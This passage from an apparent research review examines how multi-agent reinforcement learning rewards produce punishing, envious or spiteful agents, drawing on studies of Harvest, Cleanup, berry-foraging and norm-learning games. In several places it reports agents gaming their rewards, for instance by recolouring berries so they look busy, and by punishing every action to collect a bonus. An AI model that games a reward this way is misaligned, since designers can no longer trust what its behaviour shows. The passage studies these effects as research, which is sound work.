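An agent's reward alone is not enough to tell what the agent learned to value. Tran and Yu rewarded each pricing model for its own profit, yet the models learned a fixed markup, a reluctance to undercut or a policy of matching price cuts, depending on the opponent. The models that matched cuts were responding profitably to a cheating rival, and enforcement was a by-product.

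An agent can also earn the same reward throughout training with any of several motives. If a designer rewards an agent for hitting idlers in Cleanup, it could learn to seek that reward, to want idlers to suffer, or to fire at whoever stands among the apples. These motives lead to different behaviour only in situations that training did not include, such as when a cleaner stops among the apples to eat.

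Details of the training can still make some explanations unlikely. Tran and Yu also trained models against the cheating rival while crediting each action only with that period's profit. When the rival cut its price, the resulting model cut its own by only 3% as much. This training could not reinforce punishment through the benefit of changing the rival's later behaviour, so any punishment that appeared would have needed another source.

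### Inferring preferences from conduct

Instead of designing a test for each motive, researchers can write down a utility function with unknown weights and find the weights that best explain what an agent does. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has produced methods that can detect a negative concern for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent $i$ in a group of $n$ values

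$$r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself and $\lambda_i$ is its weight on the others' rewards. In a group of two, a negative $\lambda_i$ is the same as unconditional spite with $s=-\lambda_i$.

A researcher usually knows neither $r_i$ nor $\lambda_i$. An agent that keeps shooting a cleaner may value the apples beside the cleaner or the cleaner's loss, and if the two always occur together, its behaviour fits either explanation. Observing the agent in different groups can show which is right. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that researchers can identify every $\lambda_i$ exactly if they observe each agent in two sufficiently different groups and the agents act according to a particular kind of equilibrium.

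In simulations with three players, their best method estimated $\lambda$ with an error of 0.024 using data from several groups and 0.352 using the same amount of data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In a cooking game with three slightly antisocial chefs, the corresponding errors were 0.008 and 0.076. When the researchers built a helper for a chef using estimates from a rival method that mistook one component for the other, making the helper more altruistic failed to benefit the chef and sometimes left it worse off.

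The method assumes that $\lambda_i$ stays the same whatever the others do, so it cannot represent vengefulness. A vengeful agent with $v=0.5$ whose partner breaks the rule 20% of the time places an average weight of −0.1 on the partner's payoff. If the partner breaks the rule 80% of the time, the average is −0.4. A researcher who fitted a constant $\lambda_i$ in each case would conclude that the agent had become more spiteful, when only the partner's behaviour had changed.

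Language models add another complication because they may choose badly as well as have unusual preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates their preferences and their flaws in decision-making together. Its behavioural model allows for short-sighted planning, random lapses and a habit of repeating the previous action. The paper applies this model to three language models, each playing three social dilemmas of up to five rounds with a scripted partner.

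They also gave the models ten established tasks and five of their own to measure preferences, for example by asking how to divide money with another person. In these tasks, the models weighted their own and the other's payoff about equally, but in the dilemmas they gave the other's payoff almost no weight. The difference remained in final rounds, where there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness cannot explain it. A language model that declines to harm anyone in a questionnaire could therefore behave differently in a game, much as people's ratings of retribution in Crockett and colleagues' experiment did not match their hidden fines.

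Abels and colleagues checked their method by instructing models to hold particular preferences and then trying to recover them. When the instructions were to maximise inequality, coded as −1, the estimates from the games averaged −0.988. The method recovered extreme preferences well and intermediate ones less precisely. Researchers could check tests for spite the same way, by instructing one model to be vengeful, another to be envious and a third to punish only for deterrence, and seeing whether the tests tell them apart.

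The utility function in this study would misrepresent a spiteful model because the weight on the partner's payoff cannot be negative. The function also has a separate weight on the size of the gap between the players' payoffs. When a spiteful model is ahead, harming its partner widens the gap, which looks like a preference for inequality; when it is behind, the same harm narrows the gap, which looks like an aversion to inequality. These effects could cancel out when averaged over both situations, leaving no sign of spite in the estimates.

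Estimates of inequality aversion have a similar limitation. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate how averse Gemma, a language model from Google, is to being behind and to being ahead. Gemma accepted any positive offer and, unlike most people, showed a stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind. This is evidence against strong envy when refusing costs money, but it doesn't show how Gemma would treat someone who had broken a rule.

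To detect vengefulness, a researcher needs to fit a utility function with at least two weights on another agent's payoff, one that applies after a breach and one that applies otherwise. The researcher also needs to observe the agent with both rule-breakers and rule-keepers, some richer than the agent and some poorer, in rounds where punishing can still change behaviour and in rounds where it cannot.

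## Two reward designs that produce punishers, and whom they harm

An agent's values are hard to infer from its conduct, but a designer who writes its reward at least knows what training reinforced. Researchers have used two kinds of shaping reward to get learning agents to punish. One lowers an agent's reward whenever others are earning more than it is, which gives it a reason to punish higher earners. The other rewards an agent each time it punishes a rule-breaker. In some games, both have produced agents that punish at a loss to themselves and groups that cooperate more. But neither rewards the punisher for improving anyone else's behaviour.

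### A penalty for earning less than others

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted Fehr and Schmidt's economic model of inequality aversion to reinforcement learning. In a group of $N$ players with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, player $i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha_i\,[r_j-r_i]_+ +\beta_i\,[r_i-r_j]_+\Big),$$

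where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for being behind, and $\beta_i$ the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe these as simplified models of envy and guilt. They tried a range of weights and had their best results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. With two players, an agent with $\alpha=5$ loses as much utility when the other leads by one apple as it would by losing five apples of its own.

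This formula compares final payoffs, but in a game like Harvest rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that compared only the latest rewards would be penalised whenever someone else had just picked an apple, and the penalty would vanish a step later. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running total that fades with time,

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t,$$

and used these totals to calculate the agent's reward at each step:

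$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha_i\,[e_j^t-e_i^t]_+ +\beta_i\,[e_i^t-e_j^t]_+\Big).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the constant $\lambda$ helps set how quickly past rewards fade. Every agent could observe everyone's running total.

Suppose there are two players, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, and one player picks a single apple while the other picks none. The first player's lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The other player loses 5, then 4.5, then 4.05, for a total of about 50 if nothing else happens.

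The penalty begins as soon as the other player picks the apple, whereas the damage from picking too many apples appears much later. Hughes and colleagues think this timing matters because it ties the penalty to the act that will eventually hurt the group. When they delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

### What a fine is worth to the agent that imposes it

Consider two players in a single round, with the weights 5 and 0.05 and the fining beam described earlier, which costs the shooter 1 and the target 50. If the target leads by $g$, the shooter's utility before the fine is $r-5g$. The fine leaves the shooter with $r-1$ and, for any lead below 49, puts the target $49-g$ behind. The shooter's utility is then

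$$r-1-0.05(49-g)=r-3.45+0.05g,$$

so the fine has changed it by

$$5.05g-3.45.$$

A fine raises the shooter's utility whenever the target leads by more than about 0.68 apples. The gain is 1.6 when the target leads by one apple and 47.05 when it leads by ten. If the target is level or behind, a fine lowers the shooter's utility by 3.45.

An agent with only the penalty for being behind gains $5g-1$ by shooting, so shooting is worthwhile once the other agent's lead exceeds 0.2. Using running totals also lowers the threshold. With $\gamma\lambda=0.9$ and both weights, the threshold falls to about half an apple if we sum the later penalties without discounting, because the shot reduces the shooter's reward once, while the lead would have reduced it at every later step.

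Larger groups raise the threshold, because a shooter also falls behind the bystanders. Suppose that in a group of five, the shooter and three bystanders are level and the target leads them by $g$ apples. The fine then changes the shooter's utility by $1.2625g-5.3625$, so the target must lead by more than about 4.25 apples for the shot to be worthwhile.

Under this formula, the gain from fining a player who is ahead is the same whether it leads because it picked the last apple in a patch and left the ground bare, because it picked carefully where apples were plentiful, or because it started in a better place. The formula for vengefulness, by contrast, included $B_j$, which was 1 only if the target had broken a rule.

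The size of the fine doesn't depend on the offence either, since the beam removes 50 whether the target leads by one apple or forty. After one shot, the target is usually so far behind that the shooter has no reason to fire at it again until the loss fades from the running totals or the target earns enough to catch up.

### Why it worked in Harvest and failed in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in both games. Agents rewarded only for their own apples and fines did badly as a group in both. In Harvest, giving one agent a penalty for being behind the others was enough to sustain the supply of apples. The group ate more apples and kept eating until later in the episode. They attribute this to that agent fining those who picked too much.

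Each fine reduced the group's total reward by 51, as much as 51 apples would have added. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient, because fines cancelled out a large part of what the group gained in apples. As in the experiments on people, cooperation increased without an equal gain in welfare.

The penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, partly because cooperating there requires more than holding back. Holding back is what the group needs in Harvest, so an agent that learns to keep away from the apples after a fine is already cooperating. In Cleanup, a cooperator has to go to the river and clean it. A fine makes idling among the apples less attractive, but the idler can respond by moving out of range, and the fine does not make cleaning more rewarding.

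The penalty for being ahead showed the opposite pattern. In Cleanup, when all five agents had it, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group did well without losing much to fines. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In Harvest, the same penalty helped only slightly. The penalty also works only if most of the group has it, because agents without it can exploit those that do.

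The Harvest result shows that an envious agent can make a group preserve a resource, but it does not establish that the agent fined the right agents. Hughes and colleagues measured total reward, equality, apples eaten and how late in the episode rewards arrived. They did not count how often agents fined over-harvesters or how often they fined careful pickers, so we don't know $p$ or $q$, the rates at which rule-breakers and rule-keepers, respectively, are punished.

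Their theoretical explanation assumes that defectors receive more of the fines, because avoiding the punishing agent may itself amount to cooperation, as it does in Harvest, and because punishers may avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but the second would protect punishers whether or not they broke the rule. A forced change of the kind used on pricing agents would test the assumption directly. A researcher could make one agent pick quickly in a dense patch, where this does little damage, and see whether the envious agent fines it as readily as one that strips a sparse patch. The envious agent's reward gives it the same reason to fine either one.

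### Take Apples

Hughes and colleagues also built a game in which the richer player has done nothing wrong. In Take Apples, two players sit in separate rooms, and the one on the left starts with twice as many apples. The player on the right can press a button at any time to remove all the apples the left player has not yet collected, and nobody receives them. The episode ends when no apples are left.

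Agents rewarded only for their own apples did not press the button. Agents penalized for being behind did press it, destroying apples that belonged to the left player, whose only advantage was a better start. As punishment, this harm is misdirected, because the left player had broken no rule.

Suppose the left player starts with 20 apples and the right player with 10, and both eat at the same pace. The table applies the one-shot formula, with both weights, to their final totals.

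| When the right player presses | Left player eats | Right player eats | Right player's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 10 | −40 |
| At the start | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| After each has eaten 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pressing the button raises the right player's utility by about 50 but brings it no apples. The right player does best by waiting until the two are level and then destroying exactly the other player's remaining lead. An unconditionally spiteful agent would press at the start to destroy as much as possible, so the timing of the press could help distinguish envy from spite.

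The design also rules out harm as a means of gaining resources, because the right player cannot take the apples. Deterrence is ruled out too, because the left player can do nothing that affects the right player. Hughes and colleagues present the result as a success for their model, because it reproduces choices that look irrational for a selfish agent but that people often make. Some people in money-burning games also paid to destroy others' undeserved windfalls. But the result is a warning for designers who want enforcement, because the reward that made an agent protect the apples in Harvest made agents destroy them here.

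### Agents that earn different amounts for the same work

Agents in a real group rarely have identical abilities and rewards, so some will be ahead even if everyone behaves equally well. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested this case in Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

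If a low earner and a high earner each pick ten apples, they receive 5 and 15, so the high earner leads by 10 despite picking the same number. In a two-player game with the 2018 weights and fine, the low earner would gain 47.05 by fining the high earner.

In the experiment, the low earners with the inequity-aversion reward stopped moving. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty these agents received for falling behind. The high earners then collected the apples. The penalty neither enforced a norm nor made the group more equal.

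Demir and colleagues also tested a related reward called social value orientation, which brought higher earnings and less conflict overall than the inequity-aversion reward. It uses the angle whose tangent is the others' average earnings divided by the agent's own, and penalises the agent according to how far that angle is from 45 degrees, where the two are equal. If one agent earns 5 and the other 15, the low earner's angle is about 72 degrees. The low earner can bring the angle closer to 45 by earning more or by stopping the high earner from earning.

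Under this reward, low and high earners fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting the high earners. The evidence is indirect, since these measures do not record who hit whom, but the difference in time out of the game disappeared under a different reward.

Their change was to compare each agent's running total with its own range instead of with the others' raw earnings:

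$$\text{score}_i=\frac{e_i^t-L_i}{H_i-L_i},$$

where $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far. An agent at the top of its range scores 1, whether it earns 0.5 or 1.5 per apple. They also allowed different agents to have different weights and replaced the shared record of everyone's earnings with estimates that agents passed to one another when they met. With these changes, the low earners became active again under the inequity-aversion reward, and both kinds of agent fired less.

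Normalising earnings this way could also hide real offences. Suppose one agent picks twice as fast as the others throughout the game, so its running total climbs from 0 to 10 while a careful agent's climbs from 0 to 5. Once both settle at their usual pace, both score 1. The correction removes differences caused by unequal rewards, but it can also remove differences caused by breaking the rule, because the two can't be distinguished from earnings alone.

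Researchers still use the original penalty for comparison. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes inequity-averse agents among its baselines.

### A payment for hitting marked rule-breakers

A designer can keep agents from punishing others merely for succeeding by rewarding a hit only when its target has broken a rule. Köster and colleagues did this in 2020 in their berry-foraging game. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, moved around a grid with 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent started getting only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry was responsible.

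When a taboo covered the poisonous berry, any agent that ate one was marked by a colour change that the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that fired the punishing beam at another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. The shooter also received 35 points, but only if the target was marked. This left the shooter with a net gain of 15 and removed the mark.

The researchers compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Berries were plentiful, so an agent had little to gain by driving others away from them. In Harvest and Cleanup, that gain is one motive for misdirected punishment.

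Agents learned in a consistent order. First, they stopped firing at unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked agents and did so more often. Finally, they learned to avoid the taboo berries, and correct hits fell because there were fewer offenders. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents therefore had to become competent punishers before the threat of punishment could teach anyone to comply.

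Accurate punishment did not always last. In some populations with only the taboo on poison, agents went back to hitting unmarked agents often, but this did not happen in any population that also had the pointless taboo. These relapses probably do not reflect a preference for harming unmarked agents, because agents lost 20 points for every wrong hit. Köster and colleagues note that instability is common in this kind of training and do not settle on a cause. Agents may become less accurate when offenders become rare, because they then get little practice in telling marked agents from unmarked ones.

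The pointless taboo may have helped by giving agents more chances to practise punishing offenders. Early in training, agents in these populations broke more taboos and received more punishment. Later they broke fewer taboos in total than agents in the other populations, even though twice as many berry types were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. For part of the middle of training, their groups earned more reward overall, even after subtracting the reward lost to the extra punishment. That advantage did not last to the end of training, and it tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify.

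In the published version of *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested individual agents with learning switched off. They placed each agent in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent and measured how long it took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless taboo punished marked agents sooner. The test did not include an unmarked agent, so it did not measure how well agents spare those that have not broken the taboo.

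### How sure a punisher has to be

These payments determine how confident an agent must be before it fires. Let $k$ be the cost of punishing, $m$ the payment for hitting a rule-breaker, and $c$ the probability that the target is one. The punisher always pays $k$ and receives $m$ only if it is right, so firing pays on average when $cm>k$, or

$$c>\frac{k}{m}.$$

Dasgupta and Musolesi used two reward designs in their 2023 study of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. An agent lost 10 points for punishing and gained 7 or 12, depending on the design, if its target was a defector.

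| Scheme | Cost of punishing | Payment if right | Net if right | Net if wrong | Break-even certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | 20 | 35 | +15 | −20 | 57% |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, lower payment | 10 | 7 | −3 | −10 | Never pays |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, higher payment | 10 | 12 | +2 | −10 | 83% |

An agent in the berry game that is 60% sure of its target gains 1 point on average by firing, even though four in ten such shots hit an innocent agent. The same agent would lose 2.8 points on average under Dasgupta and Musolesi's higher payment. The condition leaves out the target's loss, so an agent that cares only about its own reward would fire just as readily if the beam did ten times as much damage.

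A designer can make agents require more certainty before punishing by reducing the payment, but this also weakens their incentive to punish. In the berry game, with the cost kept at 20, a 95% threshold would require a payment of about 21. A correct hit would then bring a net gain of only about 1 point, less than a single berry, so agents would probably not bother to chase offenders.

Raising both numbers avoids this. If each punishment deducts 100 points and a correct hit earns 105, the threshold is still about 95%, but a correct hit brings a net gain of 5 points. Köster and colleagues similarly say the large deduction for punishing in their game matters because it keeps punishment from being "overincentivized". However, agents still learning to aim would lose 100 points with every mistake and might stop punishing before they became good at it.

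The threshold protects innocent agents less when offences are common. If an agent cannot tell offenders from others, its certainty that a target has offended is the share of offenders in the population. Under Dasgupta and Musolesi's higher reward, an agent that punishes everyone earns 0.8 per punishment on average when 90% of its targets defect, and loses 0.4 when 80% do. Indiscriminate punishment can therefore earn a net reward when most agents defect, which is when the few cooperators most need protection if cooperation is to spread.

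### What happened under the two payments

Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of five agents and repeated each experiment twenty times. In direct punishment, the two partners in a game decide whether to punish each other, while in third-party punishment, an agent that took no part in the game decides. Some populations also let agents choose their partners by reputation. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

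With the lower payment, no population learned to punish and none reached cooperation. Reputation was supposed to make up for the net loss of 3, since agents with good reputations might be chosen more often. Reputation did make punishing defectors worthwhile in the model by Hilbe and Traulsen. The agents here did not learn to punish for the sake of reputation, perhaps because the benefit came later and depended on how others chose their partners. With the higher payment, every population learned to cooperate.

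Cooperation took longest to emerge under direct punishment. For roughly the first 140 of 2,000 episodes, the agents punished a great deal, but their targets were often cooperators, which gave the others little reason to cooperate. Their targeting then improved quickly, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350.

Random exploration explains some of this early punishment of cooperators. At the start, the network that controls punishment explored about 89% of the time, and since it had two options, it punished at random in about 44% of cases. But agents in the third-party populations explored just as much, and a larger share of their early punishment fell on defectors. Defection was high under direct punishment, which should have raised the share there, so a lack of defectors can't explain the difference. The agents using direct punishment seem to have been worse at targeting defectors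 at first.

Later the positions reversed. Agents using direct punishment learned to punish almost only defectors, while those using third-party punishment kept punishing some cooperators. As cooperation spreads, a smaller share of punishment hits defectors even if agents aim as well as before. But the third-party populations also punished more in total, despite having fewer defectors, so they punished cooperators more often than the direct-punishment populations did.

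Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third-party punishment produced cooperation so quickly that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. The relapses in the berry game may have a similar cause. In both cases, successful enforcement would remove the examples of defection that punishers need to stay accurate.

These mistakes reduced total reward. Under the higher reward for punishing, punishing a defector takes 3 from the target and gives the punisher 2, for a combined loss of 1. Punishing a cooperator takes 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher, for a combined loss of 13. Populations with third-party punishment cooperated more than those with direct punishment but earned less total reward. Populations with both kinds cooperated the most and earned the least, because agents had twice as many opportunities to punish the wrong target.

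### What each reward makes worth hitting

The two designs give an agent different reasons to fire. The table shows when firing raises the shooter's reward in a simple one-shot case. Here the shooter knows what the target has done, and "ahead" means ahead by at least one apple.

| Target | Penalty for being behind | Payment for hitting rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaker who is ahead | Yes | Yes |
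| Rule-breaker who is level or behind | No | Yes |
| Rule-keeper who is ahead | Yes | No |
| Rule-keeper who is level or behind | No | No |

The penalty for being behind works as enforcement only where breaking the rule is the main way to get ahead. This is true in the token game, so the two rewards mostly favour punishing the same agents there. They favour punishing different agents in Take Apples, and whenever agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. An envious agent also ignores an offender who gains nothing. For example, it has no reason to fine an agent that strips a patch bare but remains poorer than everyone else.

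The designs also differ in whether they reward the harm itself. Suppose the beam still lowers the shooter's reward but no longer takes anything from the target. An agent penalized for being behind would have no reason to fire, because firing would not reduce the target's lead. An agent that receives a bonus for each hit on a marked agent would still have the same reason to fire. It may therefore learn to want the bonus without caring whether the target suffers.

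A test in the final round would not reveal this difference. An agent rewarded for each hit would go on punishing offenders when nothing remained to deter, just as a vengeful agent would. Köster and colleagues say that their reward for punishing could represent either an internal drive or an outside incentive. An internal drive gives the agent a taste for punishing wrongdoers whatever the consequences, while an agent with an outside incentive punishes to earn the reward. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until someone removes the reward or makes the beam harmless.

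### The punisher's interest in other agents' offences

In the token game, contributors earn more once a free rider reforms, so punishers benefit when offences stop. Rewarding punishers for each correct hit can make them benefit when offences continue.

In the berry game, the first agent to hit a marked agent gains 15 points, nearly as much as four berries are worth. The marked agent's offence, eating a poisonous berry, harms only itself. If a share $d$ of the agents within range are marked and the punisher never makes a mistake, it gains on average $15d$ points for each agent it meets. It therefore gains the most from punishing when every agent offends, and nothing when none do.

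The effect depends on whether the punisher was the victim of the defection. A third-party punisher in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study loses nothing when a stranger defects against someone else and gains 2 by punishing the defector, so it does better when there is an offence to punish. A direct punisher also gains 2, but the defection has lowered its own payoff, so it benefits from the offence only if the 2 exceeds that loss.

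A punisher with this interest has no reason to prevent an offence that it could punish afterwards. It would not warn another agent about a taboo, and it would gain from tempting one to break it. It would also prefer a mild punishment that leaves the target willing to offend again to an equally rewarded severe one that reforms it, because deterrence is a side effect that reduces its future reward.

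Neither study reports agents encouraging offences, and the environments gave them little means to do so. Offences fell in both studies, even though each punisher would have earned more if the offences had continued. The punishers could not stop this decline because every agent was also a potential target and learned from its own losses. An agent that can persuade others, control what they know or limit their options would have more ways to keep offences going.

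Even a punisher that never encourages offences loses its source of reward when offences become rare. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with direct punishment but no partner choice, cooperation rose and fell in small cycles after about episode 750. As more agents cooperated, there were fewer defectors to punish for a net reward, so agents punished less and some free riding returned. Rewarding punishment solves the second-order free-rider problem while offences are common, but it gives agents no reason to stay ready to punish when offences are rare.

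### When the payment replaces the game

Rewarding agents for punishing can also draw them away from the task the reward was meant to support. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* compares its method with two earlier ones that add such rewards during training. One of its tests is the Coin Game, where each of two agents has a colour. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

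One of the earlier methods rewards agents for punishment that follows the group's consensus about what is wrong. Both agents ended up punishing every action and neither learned to collect coins, so they maximised the added reward while earning almost nothing from the game. The other method rewards an agent for penalising actions that it has correctly predicted. In three of the four games tested, its agents earned less for the group than agents trained without that kind of reward. The paper reporting these results proposes a rival method, and better settings might have improved both earlier ones. Still, the results show how readily agents can come to get most of their reward from punishing.

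In the berry game, the designer decided which acts left a mark, so agents could not earn more reward by treating other acts as offences. That limit disappears when two agents' own agreement determines what counts as wrong. If both come to treat every action as an offence, they can be rewarded for punishing any action, even when there is no cooperation to protect.

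## Agents that learn the rule from what the group punishes

Rewarding agents for punishing in line with the group's consensus backfired in the Coin Game, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues had earlier obtained cooperation in larger groups with a related reward (*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, 2021). In their Classifier Norm Model, each agent learns to predict what the group will punish by watching whom the others hit, without being given a list of offences. It earns a bonus for hitting the same kinds of target.

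### How the agents learn a rule

Agents in this study carry a zapping beam. Firing it uses the shooter's turn but doesn't reduce its reward. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second hit while the mark lasts subtracts 10 from the target's reward and removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

Punishment is public because every agent has access to a record of all the shots in the game, though not to the other agents' rewards or policies. The agents then learn in a loop.

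1. Whenever one agent has another within range, it has an opportunity to punish. The record labels the opportunity $z=1$ if the agent fires and $z=0$ if it holds fire.
2. The record also stores $c$, the image the agent saw just before it decided.
3. Each agent trains its own classifier $\Psi$, a neural network that estimates from $c$ how likely a shot is.
4. The agent earns a bonus for a shot that its classifier predicted and pays a penalty for one that it did not.
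5. The agents' shots go into the record, from which every classifier learns again.

Over $M$ opportunities, training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\Big[z\log\Psi(c)+(1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big].$$

If the classifier puts the chance of a shot at 90%, it adds 0.11 to the sum when the agent fires and 2.3 when it doesn't, so confident mistakes cost the most. The agent's own reward then changes by

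$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi(c)\ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi(c)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it holds fire.}\end{cases}$$

In the main runs, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$ (0.4 and 0.2 in one game, 2 and 1 in the other). An agent that never fires loses nothing, so the bonus alone has to overcome the second-order free-rider problem.

Shots are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier on equally weighted samples of shots taken and shots withheld. The best prediction for a kind of target therefore reaches 0.5 whenever the group fires at that kind more often than it fires on average, even if it does so far less than half the time. Suppose agents have 1,000 chances to hit agents that plant red berries and take 20 of them, and 1,000 chances to hit agents that plant blue berries and take 40. The average is 3%. The best predictions are about 0.40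 for red planters and 0.57 for blue ones, so every agent gains by hitting a blue planter, although the group passed up 96% of its chances to do so. This helps explain what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in early random play grow into firm rules.

### Two games with more than one way to cooperate

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of 384 berry sites, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group can harvest most if it settles on one colour. Eight agents get a reward of 2 for eating a red berry, and the other eight get 2 for a green one. Each agent gets 1 for any other colour, so none prefers blue. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so agents have a reason to leave it to others.

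Clean Up with Startup Problem replaces the waste in Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so agents that clean different kinds undo each other's work.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey if it keeps eating without working. The classifier can therefore find a rule in a single image.

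Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm without the bonus. Collective return, which counts losses from being hit but not the bonuses, rose in both games. The paper reports the gains as learning curves averaged over runs, and individual runs varied widely. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half the field on average.

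The number of shots per episode did not visibly change in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the higher returns must have come from a change in how agents used the beam rather than from punishing less.

The researchers estimated how likely agents of each colour were to be shot in the berry game, comparing grey agents and agents of the second most common colour with agents of the leading colour. With the bonus in place, both free riders and agents that planted the wrong colour were more likely to be shot. These gaps resemble $p-q$, the difference between the rates at which rule-breakers and rule-keepers are punished, with the group's own pattern as the rule. They show which behaviour punishment discouraged, but not that the punishment outweighed the gain from free riding. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of that, because fields that had become nearly a single colour mostly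 stayed that way, apart from some drift in blue fields.

### Every shot counts as disapproval

Agents in both games also have a selfish reason to fire, because a frozen rival cannot eat. These shots look the same in the record as shots at free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern the classifiers learn may be as simple as shooting an agent that might compete for a visible berry. Instrumental harm can become a rule this way. If agents near berries are shot more than average, the classifiers predict shots at them, and agents with no interest in those berries start firing for the bonus.

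The bonus does not remove the selfish reason to shoot either. In the berry game, the penalty for a shot against the rule was 0.4 and even the least valued berry is worth 1, so a shot that won the shooter one berry still brought a net gain. In the cleaning game, the penalty of 2 was larger than the value of an apple, which is 1. When the researchers set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 in that game, a shot against the rule would bring a net gain of 0.1 if it won the shooter an apple. With these settings, collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of agents without the bonus.

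In an earlier version of the berry game, agents also learned to look as if they were working when little work remained. Once one colour fills the field, hardly anything needs replanting, and agents that eat turn grey and look like free riders. To avoid this, the agents rapidly recoloured berries. Vinitsky and colleagues removed the behaviour by making agents turn grey less often as one colour took over.

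### When the classifier keeps learning

In the main runs, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps, while the agents kept learning how to act. They then tried ten runs of the cleaning game in which the classifiers never stopped learning. In those runs, collective return rose sharply early on but soon fell.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause but offer two possibilities. A network that no longer meets free riders may forget that the group punishes them, and free riding can then return. Or free riding may have declined faster than random shooting, so that many of the remaining shots hit cooperators and the classifiers learned to recommend punishing them.

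Weighting shots and held fire equally can easily lead classifiers to mark cooperators as targets. If everyone cooperates and agents still fire at random now and then, shots and held fire occur in the same circumstances, so the best prediction for a cooperator is 0.5, which is enough to earn the bonus. The prediction was lower while free riders drew most of the fire, so successful enforcement removes cooperators' protection. The same may have happened in the berry game of Köster and colleagues, where some populations went back to hitting unmarked agents.

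Stopping the classifiers prevents this decay, but the agents can then no longer revise what they have learned about the rule. They keep earning a bonus for enforcing it even if the environment changes or the rule was bad from the start.

When each agent's classifier learned only from the shots that agent had observed, groups earned more than groups without the bonus but less than groups with a public record of every shot.

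### Rules that no agent prefers

The bonus depends only on agreement with the group, so it doesn't favour cooperation or any particular way of cooperating. If agents in the berry game happen to plant blue early and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planting as approved, and the group can settle on blue. Several runs ended with mostly blue fields, although no agent prefers blue to red or green.

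The cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes the mechanism, in which members punish those who break the rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on.

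In the token game, punishment can sustain a rule regardless of its content. Suppose a pointless rule requires each of four members to throw away 10 tokens a round, and everyone else buys two punishment points against any member who refuses. A refuser saves 10 tokens but loses 18. A member who declines to fine the refuser saves 2 tokens but loses 12, because the other two punishers then fine that member as well. Each member therefore does best to obey and punish as long as the others do, even though the rule makes the group 40 tokens poorer each round. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can sustain.

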